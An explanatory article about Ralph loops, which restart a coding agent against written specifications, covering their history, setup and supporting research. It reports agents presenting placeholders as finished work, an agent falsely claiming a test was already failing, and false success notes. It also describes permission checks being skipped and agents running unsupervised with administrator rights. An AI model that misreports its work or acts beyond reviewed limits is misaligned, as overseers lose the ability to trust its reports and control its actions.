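# Ralph loops: running a coding agent repeatedly against a written specification without supervision

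## What a Ralph loop is and where it came from

A Ralph loop is a short script that starts an AI coding agent with the same prompt again and again. Every start gives the model behind the agent an empty memory, so progress survives only in the files of the project. Geoffrey Huntley, a software developer living in Australia, described the technique in July 2025 in a blog post, *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* (2025), where it takes up one line of Bash, a command language common on Linux and macOS:

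```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

`while :` starts a loop whose condition is always true, so the loop never ends by itself. `cat PROMPT.md` prints a text file containing the prompt, and the vertical bar passes that text to Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The agent works until it judges the job finished, then exits. Bash then prints the same file again and restarts the agent, which has no memory of the previous run. This repeats until somebody interrupts it.

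The line is more a sketch than a command one could paste into a terminal. Claude Code's actual command is `claude`, as Matt Pocock's beginner guide, *Getting Started With Ralph*, shows. The choice of agent hardly matters. Dex Horthy's *A Brief History of Ralph* (2026) reproduces an early version that starts Amp, Sourcegraph's agent, and Huntley asks only for a tool that does not cap tool calls and usage.

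The rest of the method is in the prompt file, where Huntley instructs the agent to study a folder of written specifications and a list of unfinished work, choose the most important item, build it, run the tests and record the result. According to the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), the expectation is that the code will converge toward the specification over many passes.

### The parts of a coding agent

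A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and continues it one token at a time. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The models Huntley was using had an advertised context window of 200,000 tokens, of which he estimated about 170,000 were usable.

The model retains nothing between requests. Huntley explains this in *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, a podcast interview from early 2026, by comparing the context window to an array, a list that a program keeps in memory. Software on the user's side stores the list, adds to it, and sends all of it to the model with each request.

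A coding agent is a language model together with a harness, which is the software around the model, and tools for reading, editing and searching files and running commands. The model cannot run commands itself, so it produces a tool call, a request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation so far and sends it all back so that the model can continue. Huntley used to do this by hand, copying code from GPT-3 into an editor, compiling it and giving the result back to the model. He estimates that a minimal coding agent takes about 300 lines of code and thinks the commercial products differ very little underneath.

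On each new pass, the agent can't consult the previous one, so it has to work out the state of the project from the files, the git commits and the results of the tests it runs. A git commit is a snapshot of the project, saved in the version-control system git, that a programmer can return to later. An automated test is a small program that runs a piece of the software and reports whether it behaved as expected.

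### The inner loop and the outer loop

Every coding agent contains a loop. The model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, and the model reads the result and requests another, until it produces a final answer. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a research prototype named Ark, treats this inner loop as the core component of an agent and caps the number of rounds. The idea is older than Ralph. In March 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Ng reported that GPT-3.5 inside such a loop scored up to 95.1 percent on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, while the newer GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent answering in one go. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that result from Huntley's method, which repeats the whole agent run and carries its state between runs in files.

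That second loop runs outside the agent. The open-source developer Armin Ronacher writes in *The Coming Loop* (2026) that it keeps a task alive past the point where the model alone would have signalled that it was done. The software running the loop can then continue the same session, insert another message, open a fresh session, or send the task to a different machine. A Ralph loop always opens a fresh session, and in its bare form it does so without checking whether the agent succeeded, failed or did nothing.

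*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) defines a "loop specification" as a trigger, a goal, a verification step, a stopping rule and a memory. Huntley's script is simpler. The end of each pass triggers the next, and files hold the goal and the memory. The script has no verification step or stopping rule, so the agent checks its work only if the prompt includes instructions to do so, and a person has to decide when to stop the loop.

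### How the technique spread

Huntley's own account begins on 26 December 2024, when he had the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an audio library in the programming language Haskell and the result shook him. He was still repeating the cycle by hand then, in the AI code editor Cursor. In February he automated it. He used language models to turn the source code of existing products into written specifications, and to write new implementations from those specifications. He says the products he reproduced include HashiCorp's Nomad and the networking product Tailscale.

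Sources disagree on when this happened. In the interview, Huntley says "February last year, almost a year ago", which means February 2025. Andrew Zigler, who co-hosted the interview, gives February 2024 in his write-up, *Mastering Ralph loops transforms software engineering with LLM automation*. VentureBeat's profile, *How Ralph Wiggum went from The Simpsons to the biggest name*, starts the story in roughly May 2025. The 2024 date is almost certainly a mistake, because Huntley remembers using Claude 3.5 Sonnet that February, and Anthropic didn't release that model until June 2024. The May 2025 date is harder to explain, but it could refer to a later stage of the same work.

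The name has two origins. "To ralph" is slang for vomiting, and Huntley says the discovery made him want to vomit because he could see where his profession was going. Ralph Wiggum is also a slow-witted boy in *The Simpsons*, and Huntley thought the script resembled him in being kind of dumb, kind of lovable and unable to give up. He chose the name around the time he first showed the technique to others, a group of about fifteen at a meetup in San Francisco. He recalls the meetup being in July 2025, but Dex, who was there and kept a dated history, puts it on 19 June.

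The blog post followed in July. In August Dex and a colleague published a field report from a hackathon, with a headline about shipping six code repositories overnight, and in September Huntley launched CURSED, a programming language he built with the loop. Most programmers hadn't heard of the technique until the last weeks of the year, after Anthropic released an official Ralph Wiggum plugin for Claude Code in December. Dex tried the plugin and was disappointed. He thought the point of the technique was to split the work into small pieces with independent context windows, and that the plugin was built as if the point were to run forever.

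Many videos about Ralph soon appeared on YouTube. On 1 January 2026, Dex and Huntley recorded a long discussion comparing the shell script with the plugin. Later that month, the newsletter Dev Interrupted asked whether 2026 was "the year of 'Ralph Wiggum'".

The makers of coding agents then built repetition into their products. According to Lulla and colleagues, Claude Code gained a `/loop` command, which runs a prompt at intervals, in March 2026. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, introduced goals in April, and Claude Code added a `/goal` command in May. A goal command keeps an agent working until a stated condition holds. PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) treats these commands as direct descendants of Huntley's script. Like the script, they keep the agent going, but a goal command sends the agent back to work when it tries to stop, without the empty memory that Dex considered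 essential at the start of every pass.

By June the wider practice was called loop engineering. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said that he no longer prompted Claude and instead wrote loops that did. Days later the software engineer Addy Osmani, in *Loop Engineering*, defined the term as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent". A Ralph loop is one simple case, but loop engineering also covers agents that start on a schedule or whenever a colleague opens a bug report.

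### What people still do

While a Ralph loop runs, nobody approves the agent's commands or has to read the code before the next pass begins, so people often describe it as coding with no human in the loop. But a human is still involved in the project around the run. While the loop was building CURSED, Huntley watched the output stream for patterns of bad behaviour and changed the prompt when he found one. For example, the agent would sometimes search the code for a feature, fail to find it, and write the feature a second time, so he added an instruction to search thoroughly and not to assume that anything was missing. He compares this to putting up a sign beside a playground slide after a child has fallen off it.

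Huntley also watched the list of unfinished work "like a hawk". Several times he threw it out and ran the loop with a separate planning prompt to produce a new one. Some mornings he found that the code no longer compiled, and he had to decide whether to go back to an earlier commit or write new prompts to fix the code. Once there were so many compiler errors that they filled the context window, so he gave them to another model, Google's Gemini, and asked for a repair plan.

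His most expensive mistake was in the specification, which defined one keyword of the language twice, for two opposing purposes. He noticed after a month. He blames himself for this and not the tool, and the post is blunt about the general point: "There is no way this is possible without senior expertise guiding Ralph." He also limits the method to new projects, says he would never use it on an existing code base, and expects it to get a new one about 90 percent done. (His website biography has since become more generous and speaks of "fully functional, production-ready software".)

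Dex did try it on existing code, with people working on the task before and after the loop ran. An engineer had complained that the team's interface code was messy. Dex spent half an hour with Claude writing down coding standards and another half hour revising them with the engineer, then started a loop with the instruction to make the code match. It ran for six hours. When he came back, the agent had reported that it was finished, so he stopped the loop and sent the result to the team. Their feedback was mostly positive, but the changes soon conflicted with other people's work and the team never merged them. In another experiment the same month, he skipped the preparation. He had one loop write specifications from half a page of notes and a second loop build from them, and he read neither the specifications nor the code. The output was bad, and when he went back to the specifications, they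 were far from what he had wanted.

How much people do during a run varies. Pocock's guide has two scripts, one for a single pass and one for running while the user is away. In an exercise for software testers, Workroom Productions has the agent wait for a person's approval after each finished task. If a pass goes wrong, the tester stops it and rewrites the instructions before the next one. Huntley's own practice by January 2026 involved much less supervision. He told his interviewers that in his personal research setup he no longer reviewed code, and that his agents ran with administrator rights on a dedicated machine and put changes straight into the live version. The human work was now preparation: writing tests, withholding the credentials an agent would need to delete a database, and feeding errors back automatically. He calls the people who do this work engineers, as distinct from developers,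 who type code.

Ronacher is less comfortable with the change. When he uses an agent directly, the model signals that it is done and he reviews the result. In an outer loop, another machine evaluates that signal, and he is "not sure what my role even is". He has had little success with loops on code he cares about, but he reports good results in porting software between languages and in performance experiments.

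### Where the method stands

Thoughtworks put the Ralph loop in the "Assess" ring of its Technology Radar, a periodic rating of tools and techniques, on 15 April 2026. "Assess" ranks below "Adopt" and "Trial" and means that Thoughtworks considers a technique worth exploring but does not yet recommend it for ordinary projects. Thoughtworks says the method is simple and avoids the decline in quality that comes with accumulated context, but uses many tokens.

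Nobody seems to know how many people use Ralph loops. In August 2026, Lulla and colleagues searched 36,487 open-source repositories and confirmed autonomous agent loops in 217 (0.59 percent). This is the best available count of loops in general, but it is nearly useless as a count of Ralph loops. Of the 217, 180 ran on events in the repository, mostly as automatic reviews of proposed changes. Nearly all the evidence came from workflow files that run on GitHub's servers, and only one of the 323 triggers detected was a shell script. A loop that somebody runs overnight on a laptop might not leave a workflow file. The same study reviewed practitioners' writing about loop engineering and found no systematic evidence for the benefits they claimed.

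Practitioners have been moving from the hand-written script to built-in commands. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, an essay of August 2026 that O'Reilly republished that November, Osmani writes that he and others played with the Ralph loop earlier in the year, largely on personal projects where a failure did little harm. He now relies mostly on the goal and loop commands of Claude Code and Codex. He lets agents work unsupervised on documentation and test coverage, but watches closely when the work touches authentication, security or finance.

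Other systems now use the pattern too. *BenchmarkAnything* (2026), a research project from October that prepares existing programs for use in processor simulators, credits Huntley and names the Ralph loop as the most critical mechanism in its pipeline. Its version adds the two things missing from the original line. It ends an iteration only when the program has passed a fixed set of checks, including one that the program runs without crashing, and it sets aside programs that can't be made to pass.

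## One pass of the loop, step by step

A pass starts when the script launches the agent and ends when the agent exits. To run unattended, the script needs slightly more than Huntley's one line. This is a shortened version of the one that Clayton Farr, in *The Ralph Playbook*, put together from Huntley's post and videos:

```
while true; do
    cat PROMPT_build.md | claude -p --dangerously-skip-permissions
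    git push
done
```

With `-p`, Claude Code runs without a person at the keyboard and exits after the agent gives its final answer. `--dangerously-skip-permissions` turns off the approval questions Claude Code normally asks before running a command, since nobody is there to answer them. This also removes Claude Code's own protection, so Farr runs the loop in a sandbox, an isolated environment. `git push` copies the new commits to a server. Farr's full script takes a mode and a pass limit, so `./loop.sh build 20` runs at most 20 building passes. The agent can make any number of tool calls within each pass.

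### The files

Huntley's project uses these files and folders:

| File or folder | Contents | Who edits it |
|---|---|---|
| `PROMPT.md` | The instructions that every pass starts with | The person |
| `specs/` | What the software must do, one topic per file | The person, with the agent's help |
| `fix_plan.md` | Unfinished work in order of priority | The agent |
| `AGENT.md` | How to compile, run and test the project | The agent and the person |
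| `src/` | The source code | The agent |

The specifications describe the finished program and should seldom change. The plan lists the gaps between the specifications and the code, so it changes on nearly every pass. `AGENT.md`, which Huntley calls "the heart of the loop", records the build command so that each new agent doesn't have to work it out again. His prompt forbids, in capitals, putting status reports in that file, which suggests that his agents kept doing so. Farr aims to keep the file to about 60 lines, because every later pass has to load whatever an agent adds.

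Other people arrange the files differently. Pocock uses a requirements document, `PRD.md`, to define the end state and `progress.txt` to record what the agent has done. In *Ralph Wiggum Loops*, the developer h0bb3 keeps the list of work in the project's issue tracker. The agent takes the highest-priority issue and labels it `in-development` so that other agents running at the same time don't take it.

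### From start to exit

Huntley's building prompt first tells the agent to study the specifications, note that the source code is in `src/`, and study the plan. Every pass loads the same material in the same way, so every agent starts from a known state, and anyone who sees bad behaviour has only a few files to check for the cause. However, each pass uses tokens to reread the specifications, which Huntley admits is wasteful.

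The agent then picks its own task. Huntley instructs it to follow the plan and "choose the most important thing", because he finds language models surprisingly good at working out what should come next. He wants one item per pass, since results get worse as the context window fills. He repeats this rule several times in the post but allows people to relax it as a project progresses. The prompt he prints at the end, from late in the project, has the agent choose "the most important 10 things". If the loop starts going wrong, he advises returning to a single item.

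Before writing anything, the agent searches the code, following the instruction "don't assume not implemented". Coding agents search with ripgrep, a program that finds text patterns in files, and a search for the wrong word finds nothing even if the feature exists. Huntley considers this unreliability the technique's critical weakness.

Subagents, which are helper agents with their own context windows, do much of the searching and writing. A subagent can read thirty files and return one paragraph, and only the paragraph enters the main agent's window. Huntley wants the main agent to act mostly as a scheduler. His prompt allows up to 500 subagents at once, but only one for building and testing. He writes that the feedback would be bad if hundreds of them ran the build and the tests, presumably because each would be testing code that the others were still changing.

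After changing a piece of code, the agent runs the tests for it. If they fail, the agent revises the code within the same pass. Farr points out that nothing technical limits how long this can take, so the length of a pass depends on the size of the task and whether the tests eventually succeed.

Once the tests pass, the agent updates the plan, commits and pushes. If the build also has no errors, it creates a git tag with a version number such as 0.0.1, so the person can return to a working state. The commit instruction uses `git add -A`, which includes every new or changed file in the folder, even one left behind by an earlier pass that crashed. That may be one reason Huntley describes his repository as "full of garbage, temporary files, and binaries".

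Huntley's prompt doesn't tell the agent to exit, so the pass ends with the agent's final answer. h0bb3's prompt does ("One issue per cycle, then exit"). h0bb3's agents worked in a git worktree, a second working copy of the project in its own folder, and they kept crashing because they deleted the folder while their command shell was still inside it. h0bb3 had to add an instruction to move out of the folder first, and estimates that this removed about 90 percent of the crashes.

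### The standing rules in the prompt

After the numbered steps, Huntley's prompt lists seventeen standing rules, numbered 999, 9999 and so on. Farr takes a longer number to mean a more important rule.

Several rules require the agent to leave notes for later agents. When it documents a test, it must explain why the test matters, because a later agent won't have that reasoning in its context window. Huntley finds that the explanation helps the later agent decide whether to delete a failing test, change it or fix the code. The agent must also keep the plan current, remove completed items when the file gets large, and update `AGENT.md` when it has needed several attempts to find the right command.

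The agent must also fix or write down any bug it notices, even one unrelated to its task, and repair unrelated tests that fail. This can conflict with the rule of one item per pass, because a small task can turn into a long series of repairs. The agent may add logging to find a fault. It must keep "single sources of truth" and write no adapters, which are layers of code that translate between old and new versions of something. It must not write placeholders, which compile but don't do the job. The rule against placeholders ends with "DO IT OR I WILL YELL AT YOU", and Huntley warns that agents may ignore this rule early in a project.

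One rule lets the agent correct the specifications if it finds inconsistencies in them. This is convenient when nobody is available to fix them, but it also lets the agent change the documents that define what it is supposed to build.

The remaining rules make sense only for CURSED. The agent must write the standard library in CURSED itself, not Rust, begin with the testing tools, and keep each library's tests and README file beside its code. It may use up to 1,000 subagents when writing several libraries at once. Huntley advises against copying the prompt because it grew out of the failures he saw in one project.

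### The planning pass

A building pass works from a plan, which Huntley produces beforehand by running the same loop with a different prompt. The agent starts from the existing `fix_plan.md`, which it is told "may be incorrect", and uses up to 500 subagents to compare the source code with the specifications. It then lists everything the code still lacks, in order of priority. A second task repeats the comparison for the example programs.

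The agent also looks for TODO comments, minimal implementations and placeholders, so a planning pass can catch shortcuts that the agent reported as finished work during a building pass. If the agent finds that a whole library is missing from the standard library, it writes a specification for that library and adds the library to the plan.

Farr's version of Huntley's planning prompt adds a ban on writing code ("Plan only. Do NOT implement anything"). Farr says that planning often takes only one or two passes. He regards the plan as disposable and would make a new one after a significant change to the specifications, when the agents start repeating work, or when he no longer knows what is done. A planning pass takes little time compared with a night of building from a bad list.

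### Two passes on a small program

Suppose somebody uses the loop to build a command-line program for recording expenses. A planning pass has produced this `fix_plan.md`:

```
- `add` saves an amount, a category and a date
- `report` prints the total for each category
- `report --month` limits the totals to one month
- `export` writes all records to a CSV file
```

The first agent picks `add`. It searches for code that stores records, finds none, and writes the command and its tests, which pass. While trying the command out, it notices that `add` accepts 30 February as a date. The prompt allows it to fix the bug or write it down, and it writes it down. It then removes the finished item, commits and exits, leaving this plan:

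```
- BUG: `add` accepts impossible dates such as 30 February
- `report` prints the total for each category
- `report --month` limits the totals to one month
- `export` writes all records to a CSV file
```

The second agent starts with no memory of any of this. It reads the files, picks the bug and searches for code that handles dates. In `src/dates.py` it finds a function from an earlier pass that already rejects impossible dates, which the first agent's search had missed. So it changes `add` to use that function instead of writing another one. It adds a test, with a comment explaining that a wrong date would end up in the wrong monthly report. The plan after the second pass is shorter:

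```
- `report` prints the total for each category
- `report --month` limits the totals to one month
- `export` writes all records to a CSV file
```

A token budget for the first of these passes might look like this. The figures are invented, except for the 5,000 tokens for specifications, which Farr recommends.

| What enters the main agent's context window | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's own instructions and tool descriptions | 15,000 |
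| The prompt and `AGENT.md` | 2,000 |
| The specifications | 5,000 |
| The plan | 1,000 |
| Search results and source files | 25,000 |
| New code and tests | 12,000 |
| Build and test output | 6,000 |
| Plan update and commit | 2,000 |
| **Total** | **68,000** |

This is 40 percent of the roughly 170,000 tokens that Huntley considered usable in 2025. The first four rows, 23,000 tokens in total, are needed to start any pass. An agent that went on to a second item of the same size in the same session would not have to load them again, but its window would hold 113,000 tokens by the end, and 158,000 after a third item. Huntley had noticed the output of Claude 3.7 getting worse at around 147,000 to 152,000. A subagent that did the searching and returned a summary of 2,000 tokens would reduce the first pass to 45,000 tokens in the main window.

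Context size varies among today's models. OpenAI doesn't give a single figure for Codex, but Codex displays the remaining space as it works, so the simplest way to get a number is to look there. Farr's prompts mention Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, but he still plans with an advertised window of "200K+" tokens and counts about 176,000 as usable. The example pass would take up about 7 percent of a one-million-token window. The extra room is useful only if the model works as well with a long history as with a short one, and doubt about that is the main reason for restarting.

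### Keeping the same session running

A Ralph loop depends on the agent exiting. The companies that make coding agents have also built features that keep one session going, and these differ in what starts the next round of work and what ends the run:

| Design | What starts the next round | What the agent remembers | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from outside | The script launches a new agent | Only what it reads from files | A person, or a limit in the script |
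| Anthropic's plugin | A hook blocks the exit and returns the same prompt | The session so far | A completion phrase or an iteration limit |
| Claude Code's `/goal` | A second model judges that the condition doesn't hold yet | The session so far | The condition holds or looks impossible, or an error needs a person |
| Codex goals | Codex is idle and the goal is active and within budget | The session so far | Evidence of success, a blocker, the budget, or the user |

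A hook is a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed moment, and a Stop hook runs whenever Claude finishes responding. *深入解析 Claude Code 的 Ralph Loop Stop Hook*, a Chinese-language walkthrough by osisdie, explains the plugin's 191-line script. The user supplies a prompt, an iteration limit and a completion phrase such as "DONE", and the plugin saves them in a small state file in the project. When the hook runs, the script looks for that file and lets the session end normally if there is none. Otherwise, it checks the iteration count and then searches Claude's last message for the phrase. If it finds an exact match, it deletes the file and ends the loop. If not, it adds one to the count, blocks the exit and sends the original prompt back into the session.

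Dex's main complaint about the plugin was that it gave up the independent context windows, but he also had practical ones. It failed in cryptic ways unless he turned off permission checks, and it put its hooks where he couldn't find them. The hook also affected every Claude session in the same directory. If he deleted the state file before stopping the loop, Claude stopped working in that repository until he disabled the plugin. Roosevelt, a developer who often runs several sessions in one project, also had trouble with shared hooks when a session he had opened for a quick fix got pulled into another session's loop.

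The script that osisdie describes deals with some of this. It stores the ID of the session that started the loop, ignores all other sessions, and lets the session end if the state file is missing. Even so, osisdie discovered the plugin only because a hook that came with Anthropic's collection of plugins kept producing an error message after every response. According to Anthropic, Claude Code itself now overrides a Stop hook that has blocked eight times in a row without a tool call in between, though users can raise the limit.

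The plugin's page, Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, lists 196,527 installs and describes a loop that still runs inside one session, which is the part Dex minded most. In *Why the Anthropic Ralph plugin sucks (use a bash loop instead)*, Pocock (2026) illustrates the objection with a session whose context window is 20 percent full after one task, 35 percent after two and 50 percent after three. He thinks models begin to make worse decisions at about 40 percent. He didn't measure these percentages, and he leaves out compaction, in which Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary when the window fills up. But compaction happens well after 40 percent, so it doesn't answer his objection.

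Claude Code's `/goal` command uses a Stop hook too. The user types a condition, such as all the tests in a folder passing. After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. The model classifies the condition as met, not yet met, or impossible to meet. If it isn't yet met, Claude continues, with the model's reason as guidance. The agent doing the work keeps its history. Only the check is done by a fresh model, which Anthropic presents as an advantage. That model can't run commands or open files, so its decision is based only on what appears in the conversation.

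Anthropic says that if the context window overflows and compaction can't fix it, Claude Code clears the goal and the user has to set the goal again. In a Ralph loop, the user would normally lose one pass to the same overflow.

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* makes the best case for staying in one session. It ties a goal to a single thread because the thread holds the files Codex has inspected, the commands it has run and its reasoning so far. It recommends goals for tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as making a program faster by trying changes and measuring the results. A Ralph loop can do this work too, but only if each agent writes down what it tried and why that failed, and the next agent reads the notes.

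Codex continues automatically only when nothing else is pending in the thread. If an automatic turn makes no tool call, Codex doesn't start another, which prevents an endless series of turns that only produce text. Before it can mark a goal complete, the model has to compare the objective with evidence such as test results. When the budget runs out, Codex is supposed to summarise its progress and stop, and OpenAI doesn't count this as success.

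Compaction is again the weak point. Anthropic acknowledges that summarising a conversation can lose important details and suggests using a hook to restore them afterwards. In July, *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that after compacting a long session, Codex could drop the messages that keep a goal going, so the agent lost track of its original objective. A Ralph loop avoids this failure because the script reads the prompt from disk at the start of every pass.

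## Why restarting the agent makes progress

A restart throws away everything the agent has worked out about the project, and the next agent has to use tokens to reread the same files. Four benefits might make up for this. A model may work better with less text in its context window, and it may be less likely to repeat its own mistakes when they aren't in the context. A hard task gets several attempts, and files preserve details that a summary would lose. Each has some experimental support, though hardly any of it comes from experiments on Ralph loops.

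### A full context window

Restarting the agent removes the old search results, abandoned code and test output that pile up in the context window during a long session. A language model weighs the preceding tokens when it chooses the next one, so this leftover material draws attention away from the few lines that matter for the current step.

The broadest test of how text length affects models is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026). All 26 models tested with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of text did worse with the longer text, with a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Much of the loss came from invented answers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made things up 42 percent of the time at the shorter length and 54 percent at the longer one. A coding agent has an advantage here because it can reopen a file or run the program when unsure.

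*The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of the loss, 1 to 2 percent per 100,000 tokens for models of Anthropic's Opus class. At that rate a session of 150,000 tokens would lose 3 percent at most, which alone would be little reason to restart. But the figure comes from about 60 working sessions, nobody has validated it independently, and the paper takes the decline as an axiom.

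Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that a user could state in one complete message and revealed the same information piece by piece over several turns. The performance of 15 models fell by an average of 39 percent, and models that went wrong did not recover. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the drop occurs because the models misread what the user wants, not because they become less capable. If so, the remedy is to state the whole task at once, as Huntley's prompt and specifications do at the start of every pass.

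Newer models still show the drop, though it is smaller. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in September on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell by 0.137 and Grok 4.5's by 0.164, while the much older GPT-4o's fell by 0.193.

They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies were the cause. They replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027. It rose by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks. In a smaller sample, they repeated the filler until it was as long as the original replies, and the effect was almost the same, so the content of the replies mattered more than their length. The conversations were short, with at most 1,000 tokens per reply, so the results don't show what happens in a session a hundred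 times longer. The coding result does suggest that earlier replies contain work the model needs, so a Ralph loop can discard the conversation only because the code is still on disk.

The evidence on long coding sessions comes mostly from practitioners' experience. In AI Engineer's conference panel *The Great Loops Debate* (2026), Dex suggested that beginners stay around 100,000 tokens. He might allow 200,000 with a million-token window, but keeps his hardest problems under 60,000. Huntley is still uncomfortable above 100,000. Neither measured these limits. Dex also resets an agent if it gets stuck on a failing test, starts making strange changes, and then wrongly claims that the test was failing before it began.

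### Mistakes that stay in view

A language model learns by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more of them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple task. The model had a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. On every turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

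The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with their own to control how many were wrong. With a history of correct answers, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone hardly reduced their accuracy. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Making the models larger did not reduce this effect, but removing the history did, and restarting the agent also removes the history.

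However, Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many coding agents now run on models that reason this way, so the effect may be weak in a modern Ralph loop. But keeping a running total is much simpler than writing software, and the same researchers also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including one about online shopping.

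Later tests have mostly used small or openly available models. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered difficult multiple-choice questions in conversations that already contained wrong answers, and more than 75 percent of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), agents built on small models repeated tool calls they had just seen fail, and became more likely to do so after each repeat. Telling the model not to repeat the call made a repeat slightly more likely.

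*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) comes closest to testing a restart. It had small models retry short programming tasks they had failed. Models that saw their failed program wrote nearly the same program again in 33 to 68 percent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 percent when they saw only the original task. The two smallest Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, solved 6 to 7 percentage points fewer tasks when they saw the failed program. Adding the test output made no measurable difference. At 7 billion parameters, the effect of seeing the failed program was too small to distinguish from chance. Across six configurations, the harm from seeing a failed program shrank as the model's first attempts got better, so it could be close to zero for the far stronger models that people use in Ralph loops.

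Restarting the agent clears the failed conversation, but the failed code stays in the folder unless a person or the script restores an earlier commit. The next agent can still build on a bad approach.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a mistake is removed from an agent's history but remains in its work. Their agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. The researchers froze 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continue every run with the wrong value still in the grid. With the original history, the two models got 50 percent of the next few entries right. Accuracy fell to 44 percent when the researchers edited the history to show the earlier agent entering the correct value. A note that identified the mistake and gave the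 correct value raised accuracy to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for an uninformative note of the same length.

This weakens the simple case for fresh starts, because clearing the conversation can do harm by hiding a mistake that is still in the code. Huntley's rule that agents must fix or write down every bug they notice helps, but an agent can't write down a bug it missed. The experiment favours notes more than a real project would, because its notes contained the right answer. None of its conditions gave the new model an empty history, so it doesn't measure the effect of a restart directly.

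Restarts can also discard useful experience. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8 percent of later ones, and from 76.0 percent when the later error was of the same type. Pakhomov and colleagues also describe an experiment in which agents using small models repeated a failed call most often when the researchers deleted the failed step and let them retry from a clean context, with no record of the failure to steer them away from it.

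### Several attempts at the same task

Suppose an agent has a probability p of completing a task on one pass, and the passes are independent. The chance that at least one of k passes succeeds is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If each run has a 30 percent chance of success (p = 0.3) and the agent runs five times (k = 5), the chance that all five runs fail is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 83 percent, even though any single run will probably fail.

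The formula assumes that something recognises a success and keeps it. If a mistake on any pass spoils the result for good, each extra pass lowers the chance of a good result. On the conference panel, Greg Pstrucha, a developer at the software company Sentry, described a loop with a 5 percent chance of error on each pass. The chance of no error is 60 percent after ten passes and 36 percent after twenty. A loop that repairs its mistakes would do better than these figures suggest. The 83 percent is too optimistic if the loop's tests sometimes pass broken code.

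The passes also aren't independent, mainly because tasks differ in difficulty. Verma's smallest Qwen model solved 56.6 percent of the tasks on the first attempt and 74.9 percent after eight retries that started from the original task. If every attempt had had a 56.6 percent chance of success, nine attempts would have solved more than 99.9 percent of the tasks. The model solved some tasks on the first attempt but failed others all nine times. About half of the improvement came from the first two retries.

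An average success rate can hide this. If half the tasks have a 60 percent chance of success on each pass and the other half have none, the average is 30 percent, as in the first example, but five passes would complete only 49 percent of the tasks instead of 83 percent. *BenchmarkAnything* includes tasks that have no chance of success. Its loop has to turn each program into a single self-contained file, and it defers programs that can't run without loading outside libraries, on which more passes would waste tokens.

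In a Ralph loop the passes also share a model, a prompt and a set of specifications, so if one agent misreads an ambiguous sentence, the next may misread it the same way. Each pass also changes the repository. A failed pass might leave a useful test or a note about why it failed, which makes the next pass more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. Or it might leave a half-built feature that the next agent mistakes for a finished one.

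### Files as an exact memory

A file stays the same until somebody changes it, whereas a long session may be compacted several times, with each summary based partly on the one before. Huntley compares this to repeatedly uploading and downloading a video, which loses some quality each time. He told LinearB in an interview that he keeps the context small "so I never get a compaction event".

codecentric's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop* (2026) gives a small example. A developer at the German software consultancy had an agent build a web application for Ralph Wiggum quotes in 16 phases, one per pass, each with a fresh context and the specification on disk. The result was a working app with tests. The sixteenth agent therefore had the accessibility requirements in writing and didn't depend on fifteen phases of conversation. The developer didn't build the same app in one long session, so there is no way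 to know how much of the success came from the files.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) compares agents that recorded lessons with agents that didn't, using 185 mistakes that agents had made on three benchmarks. Repairs by agents that kept no lessons held at a second encounter with the task 52.4 percent of the time and through a third 42.9 percent of the time. For agents that recorded lessons, the figures were 76.9 and 67.3 percent. `AGENT.md` serves a similar purpose in Huntley's setup, although his agents usually move on to a different task, where an old lesson may be less useful.

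The notes in a Ralph loop are less exact than the code. The plan is an agent's summary of what it thinks is unfinished, and later agents can drop details from it, just as compaction can drop them from a conversation. But git keeps every committed version, so an agent that knows something is missing can look for it.

A precise note can also be false. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. They stopped an agent after it had changed a database, then independently varied whether the record included a report of success and whether the change was in the database. When the change was missing, a report of success lowered the share of tasks that the next model completed from 45 to 28 percent. When the change was present, the report raised the share from 38 to 49 percent. A plan with an unfinished item marked as done is similar to the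 false report.

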